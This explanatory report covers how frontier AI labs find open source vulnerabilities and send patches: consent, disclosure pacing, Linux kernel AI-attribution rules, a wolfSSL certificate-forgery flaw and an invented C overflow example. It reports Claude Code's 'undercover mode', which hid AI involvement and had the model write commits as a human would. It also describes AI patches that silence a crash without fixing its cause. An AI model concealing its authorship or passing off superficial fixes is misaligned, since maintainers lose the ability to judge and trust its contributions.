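# How frontier AI developers contribute security patches to open source projects: practice, norms and conflicts of interest

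## How open source software gets fixed, and how AI labs came to take part

Open source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, copy, change and share its source code. Much of the world's computing runs on it, including the Linux operating system, most programming languages and the libraries that encrypt web traffic. Like all software, it has bugs, and some of these are vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use to do something the software is meant to prevent, such as reading someone else's private messages. In the last few years, the companies that develop frontier AI models (AI labs, here mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with Google DeepMind) have used those models to find vulnerabilities in open source code. At first they sent the projects reports, but increasingly they also send patches, which are proposed changes to the source code that remove the vulnerability.

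### The path of a fix

A project's maintainers decide what goes into its code and release it. Only they can put a fix into the original project, which developers call "upstream" to distinguish it from the copies that others ship or modify. Everyone who ships or uses code taken from the original is "downstream".

A fix starts when a maintainer, user, academic or company-employed security researcher notices a flaw. Many discoveries come from fuzzing, which means running software on very many generated inputs to make it crash. A language model can also read the code, guess where it goes wrong, and try to write an attack that proves the guess. The guess is only a candidate finding until someone checks it. This checking, called triage, consists of reproducing the problem, removing duplicates and false alarms, and judging the severity of what remains. A reproducer (an input or small program that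 makes the bug appear on demand) prevents a lot of argument at this stage, as does a threat model (the project's statement of which attackers and uses it does and does not defend against). In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide for maintainers and researchers, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) complain of tools that report an "amazing" attack which works only for someone who already has full control of the machine, or only in a configuration that the project warns its users against.

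The finder then tells the maintainers privately, usually through a contact listed in the project's SECURITY.md file. A post in the public bug tracker would reveal the flaw to attackers while every user was still exposed. Under coordinated disclosure, the industry's convention, the finder publishes only after a fix exists or a deadline, commonly 90 days, has passed. The embargo is the period in which those who know of the vulnerability agree to keep it secret. Maintainers sometimes tell large distributors about the vulnerability during the embargo so that the distributors can prepare their own updates.

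Next, somebody writes the patch. Traditionally a maintainer did this, although finders have always been free to attach a patch to their report. Whoever writes it, a maintainer has to check whether it removes the cause or only the one crash in the report, and whether it breaks programs that relied on the old behaviour. If the maintainers accept the patch, they merge it into the project's own code. Merging alone protects almost nobody. The maintainers still have to publish a release that contains the change, normally with an advisory and a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier.

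The fix then has to reach the people who use the software. A Linux distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu ships thousands of packages and keeps many of them at roughly the same version for years, so its packagers often can't adopt the new release. Instead they make a backport, which is the fix rewritten for the older version. A router manufacturer that has built the library into its firmware needs to issue new firmware. Finally, administrators and phone owners have to install the update, and some don't.

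### Why so few people do this work

A widely used project may have only a handful of maintainers, many of them unpaid. This is partly because the licence lets a company use a library without paying its authors or even telling them, so the number of users can grow by millions while the number of maintainers stays the same. A project also cannot add reviewers quickly, because a reviewer has to know the code and have earned the other maintainers' trust. OpenSSL, the encryption library behind a large share of web servers, had one full-time developer in 2014, when researchers disclosed the Heartbleed vulnerability in it.

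Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, relays a warning from computer scientists that AI coding tools create more review work for maintainers while many projects still lack reliable funding for upkeep. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that in March 2026 low-quality AI reports were mostly going to the most popular projects, which have the most people to deal with them, and that maintainers of smaller projects were afraid of being next.

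### One flaw from discovery to installation

CVE-2026-5194, a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, shows the whole path under fairly good conditions. The library is in billions of devices, and a company of the same name develops it and sells support for it, so paid engineers were there to answer the report. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was then withholding from general release for fear of misuse.

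The flaw concerned certificates. When a program connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, which is a statement that a particular public key belongs to that site, signed by a certificate authority that the program already trusts. In ECDSA, the signature method at issue, the authority signs a hash of the certificate: a number *e* computed from the text, so that any change to the text changes *e* and spoils the signature. Let *Q* be the authority's public key, which is a point on an elliptic curve, and *G* a fixed point on the same curve that everyone knows. A signature is a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*). The verifier computes the point

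(*e*/*s*)·*G* + (*r*/*s*)·*Q*

and accepts the signature if that point's *x*-coordinate equals *r*. (The arithmetic is modular, which does not affect the argument.)

Each certificate also names the algorithm supposedly used to sign it, and an attacker who forges a certificate fills in that field too. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the company's report to the maintainers, traces the flaw to a single function. wolfSSL chose how to hash the certificate from the algorithm field and how to verify the signature from the type of the authority's key, but it never checked that the two agreed. If the field named Ed25519 or Ed448, which are outside the ECDSA family and do their own hashing, wolfSSL skipped the hashing step. The ECDSA verifier then accepted a hash of length zero, and *e* became 0.

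When *e* = 0, the first term disappears, so the check no longer depends on the certificate's contents. The attacker picks any number *k*, computes the point *k*·*Q*, sets *r* to its *x*-coordinate and sets *s* = *r*/*k*. Since *r*/*s* = *k*, the verifier also computes *k*·*Q*, finds that its *x*-coordinate is *r*, and accepts the signature. The attacker needs only the authority's public key. Anyone able to redirect a victim's traffic could therefore pose as any website to a program that relied on wolfSSL, if that copy of wolfSSL had one of the other signature families enabled.

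Anthropic sent its report on 26 March 2026, and wolfSSL acknowledged it the same day. The report included a patch that would make wolfSSL reject any certificate whose stated algorithm does not match the family of the certificate authority's key. As a second line of defence, the patch would also make the ECDSA verifier reject an empty hash. It also adjusted an existing test that expected a different error code. On 8 April, thirteen days after the report, wolfSSL released version 5.9.1 with a fix.

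It is less clear who wrote that code. In the release notes, posted to a public security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), wolfSSL thanks Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and points to the pull request (a change submitted for review) that contains the fix, but does not identify the author of the merged lines. The public description of the flaw covers hashes that are too short as well as empty ones, which suggests that wolfSSL went somewhat further than Anthropic's proposal. In its announcement, wolfSSL listed 22 vulnerabilities fixed in that release and thanked several teams for "many quality AI-assisted vulnerability reports".

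The downstream response was slower. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194*, appeared on 9 April with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. A week later, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) still marked all seven listed releases as needing evaluation. Red Hat had less to do. Its *CVE-2026-5194* explains that the MariaDB database includes its own copy of wolfSSL, but Red Hat builds MariaDB with OpenSSL instead, so its customers' copies were unaffected.

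Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* classes the flaw as a "minor issue" for two of the distribution's releases, presumably because few Debian programs depend on wolfSSL, though the entry gives no reason. That rating and the severity score of 9.3 can both be defensible. Aniszczyk and colleagues insist that outsiders cannot rate a risk for the people who bear it, since they do not know how those people have deployed the software. Still, the low rating delayed the fix. Debian's *Accepted wolfssl 5.7.2-0.1+deb13u2 (source) into proposed-updates* (2026) dates the backport for trixie, one of the two releases, to 5 July, almost three months after the upstream release, and the backport went into a staging area for a later routine update. Anthropic had already published its full report, with the steps for forging a certificate, on 2 June.

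### From reports to patches

Google has been doing this the longest. In 2016 it launched OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes important open source projects on Google's machines for free and reports the crashes privately to their maintainers. Big Sleep, which Google DeepMind and Google's security researchers presented in November 2024, used a language model to search for bugs instead. Both programs reported bugs and left the projects to fix them. By late 2025, volunteers at FFmpeg, a widely used video library, were publicly objecting to that division of labour.

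By then the labs were building tools that write fixes. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, and said it had already contributed the agent's fixes to open source projects. OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an agent that scans a codebase and proposes patches for the vulnerabilities it finds, in the same month and relaunched it as Codex Security in March 2026. Anthropic released a comparable product at about the same time. The OpenAI and Anthropic products mainly served customers who ran them on their own code, where applying a fix takes fewer steps. Anthropic says its customers patch faster than open source projects do largely because they are repairing their own software and need no volunteer's approval.

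In March 2026, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, and Microsoft with GitHub then pledged a combined $12.5 million to open source security. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, present the pledge as part of a move from identifying threats to solving them.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, twelve days after it sent wolfSSL the report. About fifty partner organisations got access to Mythos Preview to examine their own software, and Anthropic used the model to scan more than a thousand open source projects. By May the company was writing that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch vulnerabilities rather than how fast they could find them, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic has an obvious interest in advertising how much its model finds, but Aniszczyk and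 colleagues, writing partly on the maintainers' behalf, make much the same request, that researchers who report a flaw also send a proposed patch wherever possible.

Anthropic's findings reach maintainers in two ways, according to the dashboard where it tracks this work (Anthropic, 2026). In some cases, one of six outside security firms reproduces the finding, judges its severity and writes the report. In others, Anthropic sends the finding directly without that independent check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for unchecked findings.

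In *Patch the Planet*, which OpenAI announced on 22 June 2026, engineers at Trail of Bits, a security firm, act as intermediaries between OpenAI and the maintainers of open source projects. They first ask the maintainers what help the project wants, then check every finding by hand, and then develop and submit patches in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide what to merge. The first participants included Python, the Go programming language and curl, a tool and library for transferring data.

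In July Google began selling CodeMender as a managed service. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent builds and runs attacks inside the customer's isolated environment to confirm that a flaw is real. Google also brought CodeMender into OSS-Fuzz during 2026, so the oldest of these programmes now has a patching tool.

Unlike OpenAI's programme, Anthropic's newest one sends maintainers the model's reports without a human checking them first. The company announced it on 8 October in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), saying it could not find enough people to validate its models' findings. Projects enrol by submitting a pull request. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* borrows its entry criteria from OSS-Fuzz and recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports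 of serious flaws. The reports include proposed fixes (Gooding, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, 2026). curl joined this programme too. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* recounts that a fellow maintainer applied at the end of October and that the first automated email arrived early on 5 November.

Other companies are trying similar things. In one pilot, GitHub and Microsoft checked AI findings before reporting them privately to six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

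The table lists the labs' own programmes. "Sending a patch" can mean attaching a suggested change to a private report, as Anthropic did for wolfSSL, or submitting finished code for the maintainers to merge.

| Programme | Who runs it | Who checks findings before the maintainers see them | Does it send patches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Google | No person; the fuzzer supplies an input that reproduces the crash | Not originally; Google has since added CodeMender |
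| Big Sleep | Google DeepMind and Google's security researchers | A human expert at Google | Mainly reports |
| CodeMender | Google DeepMind | Automated tests, then (at launch) Google's researchers | Yes |
| Codex Security | OpenAI | Automated tests; the project that runs the tool judges the results | Yes, as proposals to that project |
| Patch the Planet | OpenAI with Trail of Bits | Trail of Bits engineers, for every finding | Yes, in the form the maintainers prefer |
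| Project Glasswing's open source scanning | Anthropic | One of six outside firms or Anthropic; some reports skip this check | Sometimes, attached to the report |
| OSS Scanner | Anthropic | Nobody | Yes, as a proposed fix in the report |

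## Getting a project's agreement and following its rules on AI-written code

An AI lab doesn't need permission to scan open source code, since the licence lets anyone read it, or to report what it finds. But every report takes up maintainers' time, and the labs' programmes differ in whether they ask maintainers first.

### Four ways to begin

Patch the Planet begins with a conversation about what help the project wants, which might be checking suspected vulnerabilities, writing patches, improving the project's automatic build and test system, or longer-term security work. This is about as full as consent gets, because the project knows who is coming and what they will work on, and OpenAI leaves the maintainers in charge of disclosure and merging. The maintainers spend some hours on explanation before they see a fix. In return they get findings that a person has checked, along with ChatGPT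 Pro and credits for using OpenAI's models. This approach is hard to scale. Trail of Bits committed its whole security research organisation to the opening round, which covered 19 projects, whereas Anthropic has scanned more than a thousand.

OSS Scanner involves much less discussion with maintainers. A core maintainer explicitly consents by enrolling the project through a pull request, and can give guidance on what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what sort of patch the project prefers. Most of the maintainers' work comes afterwards, when they have to check the findings. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports a trial in which penetration testers (people paid to attack software to find its weaknesses) assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version of the scanner. They found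 that 85 met Anthropic's standard for ordinary disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. Roughly one report in eight would therefore have been of no use to the project. That is a good rate, but the trial left out less severe findings, and Anthropic warns that the reports can contain inflated severity ratings or mistakes about a project's security assumptions.

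The German site KIberblick (2026) objects in *OSS Scanner: Anthropic verschiebt die Triage* ("Anthropic shifts the triage") that the service solves Anthropic's problem, and that whether it solves the maintainers' depends on how much time they have. This is fair, but some projects do have the time. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports that came with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify those right away.

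A project can pause OSS Scanner or leave it. A project that leaves goes back to receiving reports through Anthropic's standard process, so a maintainer can use the opt-out to turn down the unchecked reports but not to stop Anthropic's reports altogether.

With OSS-Fuzz, Google assumes agreement unless a project objects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that C and C++ projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz would start receiving CodeMender's patches without changing anything. The patches cover memory safety bugs, such as reading past the end of a buffer, and a project can turn them off in its configuration file. The maintainers had agreed to let Google fuzz their code, some of them in 2016, when nobody was offering machine-written patches. A maintainer who has not opted out may be content or may have missed the announcement.

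This consent is weak, but that matters less here because the patch comes with a bug report that the project would have received anyway, including an input that reproduces the crash. A maintainer who dislikes the patch can ignore it. Google's engineers also read every proposed patch before it goes out, but Kilian and Ingram call that review a temporary measure for the beta phase, so maintainers could have more work when it ends.

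Finally, a lab can just send a report, as outside researchers have always done. The maintainers, whose inboxes are already full, then have to work out who the sender is and whether the claim is true. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* describes a surge of automated pull requests and security reports, mostly of little use, and links it to burnout. A SECURITY.md file invites reports, but it hardly amounts to consent to receive any number of them.

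Maintainers who receive unrequested reports sometimes ask for more. In May 2026 Anthropic counted 1,129 findings that it had sent directly to maintainers "at their request", and 467 that it had reported after outside firms reviewed them. Evidently some maintainers would rather have many raw findings than a few checked ones. But these figures count findings, so a few keen projects could account for most of the 1,129.

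### Agreeing a pace

Even a project that wants reports can receive too many at once. Anthropic's disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, commits the company to contact a project before sending a large volume of findings and to try to agree on a rate that the maintainers can sustain. The policy exempts vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, which is sensible because users need fixes for those however many other reports are waiting.

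Anthropic commits only to try, and it does not define "a large volume". It also does not explain what it will do if maintainers never answer, or if they name a rate it considers dangerously slow. When maintainers don't respond, its general rule is to escalate the report to an outside coordinator after 15 days and publish when the deadline expires. A maintainer too overloaded to reply is therefore unlikely to benefit from the promise about pacing.

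The rate at which reports arrive matters because a small project can fall behind disclosure deadlines. The first email that OSS Scanner sent to curl contained 45 findings, according to Stenberg. Suppose a smaller project received the same email, and its two volunteers could reproduce three vulnerabilities a week and release fixes for them. They would need fifteen weeks to get through the list. If all 45 had arrived as ordinary reports with the customary 90-day deadline, the last few would become public before the volunteers had fixed them. Those might include a serious flaw unless somebody had sorted the list by severity first. Meanwhile, reports from everyone else would pile up.

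OSS Scanner avoids part of this problem because its unchecked findings carry no mandatory deadline. But enrolling does not fix how many reports a project receives or how often. The first scan produces a bundle of however many findings the model makes, and Anthropic decides how often to scan again, based partly on demand and partly on how widely the project is used. A maintainer's main control is the option to pause. Small projects would be better served by a limit on the number of open reports, with a new one sent when the maintainers close one.

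Slower reporting also leaves flaws in everyone's software for longer, and an attacker with a comparable model may find one while the report waits in a lab's queue. Stenberg makes a similar point about the 45 findings, saying that somebody else would probably have found and reported them if curl had not asked for them. So a lab that holds findings back should at least send the worst first. It could also tell the maintainers how many are waiting and how severe they appear to be, so that they can decide whether to speed up. Those details alone would not help an attacker.

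### Who vouches for a patch

A lab that sends code as well as reports has to follow the project's rules for contributions. The Linux kernel has the most detailed rules on AI-written code, and they depend on an older practice called the sign-off.

Every kernel patch carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by", followed by a person's name and email address. The contributor uses this line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the kernel's developers adopted in 2004 during a dispute over who owned parts of Linux. Contributors certify, roughly, that they wrote the change, or received it from someone entitled to pass it on, and that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence. They do not certify that the change works. Many other projects have copied the practice.

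Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line to a patch, because only a human can legally certify a contribution. The human who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces these rules to the 2025 Maintainers Summit, where the kernel developer Sasha Levin pressed for a written consensus. The participants insisted that a human be accountable for every patch, did not want purely machine-generated submissions, and wanted contributors to disclose their tools. Levin promised to write the rules down but did not commit to enforcing them.

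The document also sets out the steps an AI assistant must follow when used to find and fix bugs. The assistant must try to build a reproducer for any non-trivial bug, and should stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must then write a fix, which the kernel's developers call compulsory because, with very few exceptions, an assistant that can find a bug can also fix it. They recommend writing the fix in the same session, while the model's reasoning about the bug is still available to it. The assistant must build and test the fix and state plainly whatever it could not do. It then consults the kernel's threat model to judge whether the bug is a vulnerability, and hands everything to a person, because the assistant "must never send anything itself".

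A lab that only reports bugs would fall short of these rules. An automated mailing like OSS Scanner's seems to fall short too, unless a person reads and sends each report. CodeMender's patches raise a different problem in projects that require a sign-off. Google attaches the patch to a bug report, so a maintainer who commits it signs for it despite knowing much less than Google about how the model wrote it. A Google engineer who had reviewed the patch could sign it first, which would place responsibility with the side that knows more about how it was written.

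### Labelling the machine's part

The sign-off names the responsible human, and a separate "Assisted-by" line discloses the AI. According to the Linux 7.0 kernel documentation, this line should give the name of the AI tool, the exact model version and any specialised analysis tools used. The documentation's example lists Claude as the tool and claude-3-opus as the model.

Kernel developers soon disagreed about whether anyone needed this much detail. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for it in the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. Developers could identify the commits that a model might have tainted if a court ruled against that model on copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. He would not predict that the detail would ever prove useful for either purpose.

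Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, wanted to shorten the label to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information. Several developers approved Brauner's change when Corbet circulated it on 22 July 2026, but Corbet was nervous about applying it without a consensus. He noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the labels before merging patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev said he had been adding what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. This is arguably more useful to a reviewer than a version number, because a patch deserves more suspicion when the same model wrote its code and its tests.

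Brauner would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, and argued in the July thread that most people other than the core contributors didn't bother with it. In a related discussion, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, asked his colleagues to keep the label because he already found it useful for many patches in his areas of the code.

The objection that people will not comply is weaker for AI labs than for the public, because a lab knows which model wrote a patch and can label every one automatically. A lab may also send many patches from one model to many projects. If that model's patches tend to fix the reported crash but not its cause, a search for the label would find other patches to check. Labs therefore have a reason to record the exact model somewhere, even where a project asks only for "LLM". Anthropic promises in its disclosure policy to label AI-produced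 reports and the candidate patches that accompany them.

### Projects that refuse AI-written code

Other projects reject AI-assisted contributions even when they are labelled. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted to forbid contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. The ban applied to Gentoo's own work but not to the upstream software it packages, so an AI-written fix that wolfSSL merged could still reach Gentoo's users.

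A month later the operating system NetBSD added a guideline that developers should presume code from a language model is "tainted", meaning that the code's licence may not allow NetBSD to use it. Developers needed written approval from the project's core team before committing such code.

QEMU, which runs virtual machines, followed in June 2025, when its maintainers began declining any contribution they believed to contain AI-generated content. Contributors must sign off on their code to certify that they have the right to submit it, and the maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly do so while the legal status of model output was unsettled. They allowed AI for research, static analysis and debugging, as long as its output stayed out of the contribution, and would consider exceptions case by case. Such policies change often, so a lab has to read the version in force when it submits.

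AI-written code raises two copyright concerns. First, a model can reproduce code from its training data, and the licence of that code may conflict with the project's. Second, the US Copyright Office considers material with no human author to have no copyright. This is a problem for a project under a licence like the GPL, which relies on copyright to make others share their changes.

How well a lab can address these projects' concerns depends on which concern matters most to them. A lab can offer more accountability than a casual contributor by naming an engineer who will still answer questions about the patch next year. It can reduce the work of reviewing by testing patches and sending fewer. It can do much less about copyright, because its engineers' AI-written patches come from the same kind of model, trained on the same kind of data, as anyone else's.

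### Should a ban cover a security fix?

Kilian and Ingram write that Google checks each project's guidelines and withholds all CodeMender patches from projects that restrict AI code. Those projects presumably still receive the bug reports, which come from the fuzzer, but not the suggested fixes.

There is a reasonable case for exempting security fixes. An unfixed vulnerability exposes users who had no say in the policy, and a volunteer may need weeks to write what a model can write in minutes. Many security fixes are also tiny, such as adding the missing check that caused the wolfSSL flaw. There are few ways to write such a check, so it is hard to see who could claim copyright in it. Copyright is a much better reason to refuse a large contribution, such as a new ten-thousand-line driver.

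However, a plausible mistake does more harm in security code than almost anywhere else, and urgency tempts reviewers to approve a patch without checking it carefully. An exemption for security fixes would also be hard to limit. So many kernel bugs could conceivably help an attacker that a contributor who wanted to get around a ban could usually call a patch a security fix. Maintainers will also have to maintain the code, which seems a good reason to leave the decision to them.

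In most cases a lab can avoid forcing the choice by sending the report, the reproducer and an explanation of the cause in prose, mentioning that it has a candidate patch, and letting the maintainers ask for it. QEMU's rule allowed this because it permitted the use of AI for analysis and debugging. The maintainers can then write their own fix with most of the hard work already done.

Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic includes a candidate patch whenever it has the source code and its tools produce one. The policy makes no exception for projects that ban AI code. Google's practice of checking before it sends a patch is better, because a maintainer who has read a machine-written patch will find it hard to write an independent one, particularly if the fix is two lines long. Projects with a ban could help by naming in SECURITY.md someone who can grant an exception in private, since the maintainers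 cannot debate a patch publicly while its vulnerability is under embargo.

### The "undercover" mode in Claude Code

All of these rules depend on contributors admitting that they used AI. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) attributes the leak to an internal debugging file that ended up in a routine update. The leaked code was the "harness", the software around the model that instructs it how to use tools and sets limits on its behaviour (Fortune, 2026). Developers who read the code soon found a feature called undercover mode.

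A copy of the relevant file remains in a public repository titled *source dump of claude code*. Its comments describe the mode as a safety measure for contributing to public and open source projects. The mode removed all attribution from commits and pull requests and instructed the model not to reveal the codenames of unreleased models or other internal information in them. The model also wasn't told which model it was. The mode turned on automatically unless the repository was on a list of internal ones. Users could force it on but not off.

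WaveSpeed's *Claude Code Undercover Mode*, a software vendor's blog post, adds that the copies of Claude Code Anthropic gives customers lack a working version of the mode. It therefore affected only contributions by Anthropic's own staff. *Inside Claude Code*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the mode may also have let Anthropic test advanced models.

The criticism was mostly about honesty. According to *Claude Code Source Leak* by Kilo, which sells a rival coding agent, commenters on the forum Hacker News pointed to an instruction to write commit messages "as a human developer would". They saw this as an AI impersonating human developers.

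The mode removed every sign of AI, which went well beyond a company's ordinary aim of keeping a codename secret. An employee who used it to send a patch to Linux would have had to add the "Assisted-by" line by hand. A patch to QEMU would have concealed the use of AI, the one fact on which QEMU's maintainers base their decision. The leaked code shows how the tool behaved by default, but not how many patches left Anthropic this way or how often employees added a disclosure themselves.

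Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered the criticism of the mode itself. The labelling promise in its disclosure policy covers vulnerabilities the company discovers, so it would not apply when an employee sends an open source project a new feature or an ordinary bug fix. Brauner's shorter label, "Assisted-by: LLM", would reconcile the two aims, since it discloses the use of AI without identifying an unreleased model.

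## Making a fix and testing it

Before a lab can send a patch, someone has to reproduce the bug, remove duplicate reports, compare the bug with the project's threat model, find its cause, write the change, test it and review the result. Models now help with all of these steps, and writing the change is often the quickest. Knowing whether the change is right is much harder, because a patch can stop the reported crash and pass all the project's tests while leaving the vulnerability in place.

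### Confirming that there is something to fix

Reproducing a bug means triggering it again on a clean copy of the current release. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine (the program kept using memory it had already released), one Anthropic researcher reproduced it in a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues then confirmed it. They filed a report with Mozilla, along with a patch that Claude had written and the team had checked.

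The usual tool for detecting memory errors is a sanitizer, a compiler option that makes the program stop and report an error as soon as it does something like write outside a buffer. A single run without a report is weak evidence that the program has no flaw. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of a 2025 competition between automatic bug-finding systems, describes a flaw in the competition's copy of systemd that caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried each input only once discarded a correct finding.

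Duplicates are hard to identify because one bug can cause several different crashes, and separate bugs can cause crashes that look the same. In the competition, five overflows were in a single JSON-parsing function and differed only by line number, so systems that compared crashes by function merged them into one. Several teams sorted crashes by applying the fix for one, rerunning the others, and treating any that no longer occurred as having the same cause. This works only if the patch is narrow, since a patch that disables a whole feature will stop every crash in it.

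Anthropic has had trouble with duplicates on a larger scale. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its published totals in November, mainly because many of its reported findings duplicated each other. Some maintainers had presumably received two reports of the same bug.

A real bug may not be a vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* warns that models rate everything as critical unless given criteria, and that general-purpose filters are of limited help. Project documentation helped most. The security documentation of PyCA, which maintains a widely used Python cryptography library, greatly reduced false positives, and the most consistent results came from projects with an AGENTS.md file listing the documents models should read. Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer who said other AI-generated reports were usually right about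 the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project".

### Who does the checking

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for outside expertise at this stage, but they divide the work differently.

In Patch the Planet, models do the first filtering and Trail of Bits engineers do the rest. One of the programme's pipelines searches code for mistakes similar to old, published vulnerabilities found elsewhere. According to OpenAI, each suspected match must pass an initial gate, two model "judges" that look for false positives, a duplicate check and a final gate. An engineer then reproduces whatever is left, compares it with the project's threat model and reassesses its severity.

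Trail of Bits also develops the patches, so the people who established why the bug happens can judge whether the fix addresses it. For this work, the firm has announced a plugin called patching-bugs, which lets an engineer delegate developing a patch to an agent, and another called regression-hunt, which has an agent look for behaviour that the patch broke. One maintainer said the findings came with "working patches that only needed minor tweaks on our side", though the quote comes from a page of testimonials that Trail of Bits uses to recruit projects.

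Anthropic relies on its six outside firms to review candidate bugs, except for the findings that it sends directly. By 2 November 2026 the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed. That rate includes duplicates and real bugs outside the threat model, which maintainers are unlikely to fix. It therefore shows that the model seldom reports bugs that don't exist, but not how many of the bugs need a patch. On its dashboard, Anthropic also doesn't mention the firms checking the patches that accompany the reports, and a firm can be right that a bug exists but attach a bad fix.

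### One bug and two patches

A program often crashes in a different place from where it went wrong. The following C code is from an invented image library that stores one byte per pixel and reads the width and height from the file.

```c
/* Invented example */
int image_alloc(struct image *im, uint32_t width, uint32_t height)
{
    uint32_t size = width * height;
    im->pixels = malloc(size);
    if (im->pixels == NULL)
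        return -1;
    im->width = width;
    im->height = height;
    return 0;
}

int image_read(struct image *im, FILE *f)
{
    for (uint32_t y = 0; y < im->height; y++) {
        uint8_t *row = im->pixels + (size_t)y * im->width;
        if (fread(row, 1, im->width, f) != im->width)
            return -1;
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The multiplication in `image_alloc` gives a 32-bit result. If the true product is 2³² or more, C keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2³². Suppose an attacker makes a file with a width of 65,536 and a height of 65,537. The image needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, but `size` becomes 65,536, which is enough for exactly one row. `image_read` then writes the second row past the end of the buffer, using bytes the attacker chose.

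The sanitizer's report points to `image_read`, so it is tempting to add a check there:

```c
/* In image_read: stops the reported crash */
if (im->height > 65536)
    return -1;
```

The reproducer has a height of 65,537, so it no longer crashes the program. To remove the cause, the check has to go into `image_alloc`, before the multiplication:

```c
/* In image_alloc: refuses any size that does not fit */
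if (height != 0 && width > UINT32_MAX / height)
    return -1;
```

The division cannot overflow, and the condition holds exactly when the true product is too large for 32 bits. The library therefore rejects only images it could never have loaded safely.

| Test (width × height) | Height check in `image_read` | Size check in `image_alloc` |
|---|---|---|
| The reproducer, 65,536 × 65,537 | Passes | Passes |
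| The project's existing tests, on ordinary pictures | Passes | Passes |
| The reproducer with its dimensions swapped, 65,537 × 65,536 | Fails: writes one byte past the buffer | Passes |
| A valid image, 1 × 70,000 | Fails: rejects the image | Passes |
| A new unit test that `image_alloc` must refuse 65,536 × 65,537 | Fails: allocates the short buffer | Passes |

Almost every automatic patching system runs the reproducer and the existing tests, but here those checks do not distinguish between the patches. A fuzzer that starts from the reproducer and varies it would soon find something like the swapped dimensions. Comparing the program's output on many harmless files before and after the patch would reveal the rejected image. Writing the new unit test takes some understanding of the cause, but the test is worth sending with the patch because it also protects against someone reintroducing the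 bug later. It covers any other function that calls `image_alloc` and fills the result row by row, since the height check would leave such a function exposed.

The same thing happened with a real vulnerability in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces CVE-2022-1276 to a wrong constant in mruby's compiler. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array, but in one case it didn't. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as an array. The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a type check where the crash occurred. That stopped the reported crash, but similar calls elsewhere could still read out of bounds, and some calls that had never crashed still silently used the wrong arguments.

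### How CodeMender looks for the cause

Google's CodeMender automates most of this process. When it works with OSS-Fuzz, it receives the crash details and relevant source code for a bug that the fuzzer has already reproduced. Kilian and Ingram write that the agent then explores several code paths and hypotheses about the cause in parallel before it writes a patch. For the invented image library, one hypothesis might be that the loop in `image_read` runs too far, and another that the buffer is too small. The agent could determine which is right by using a debugger to see that `size` was 65,536 when the program called `malloc`.

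*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) lists the other tools available to the agent. The agent can use static analysis to examine the code without running it, for example to trace where the value of `size` came from, and dynamic analysis to observe the program as it runs. In differential testing, it runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results, which would expose the wrongly rejected 1 × 70,000 image. It can also fuzz the patched program to look for remaining crashes.

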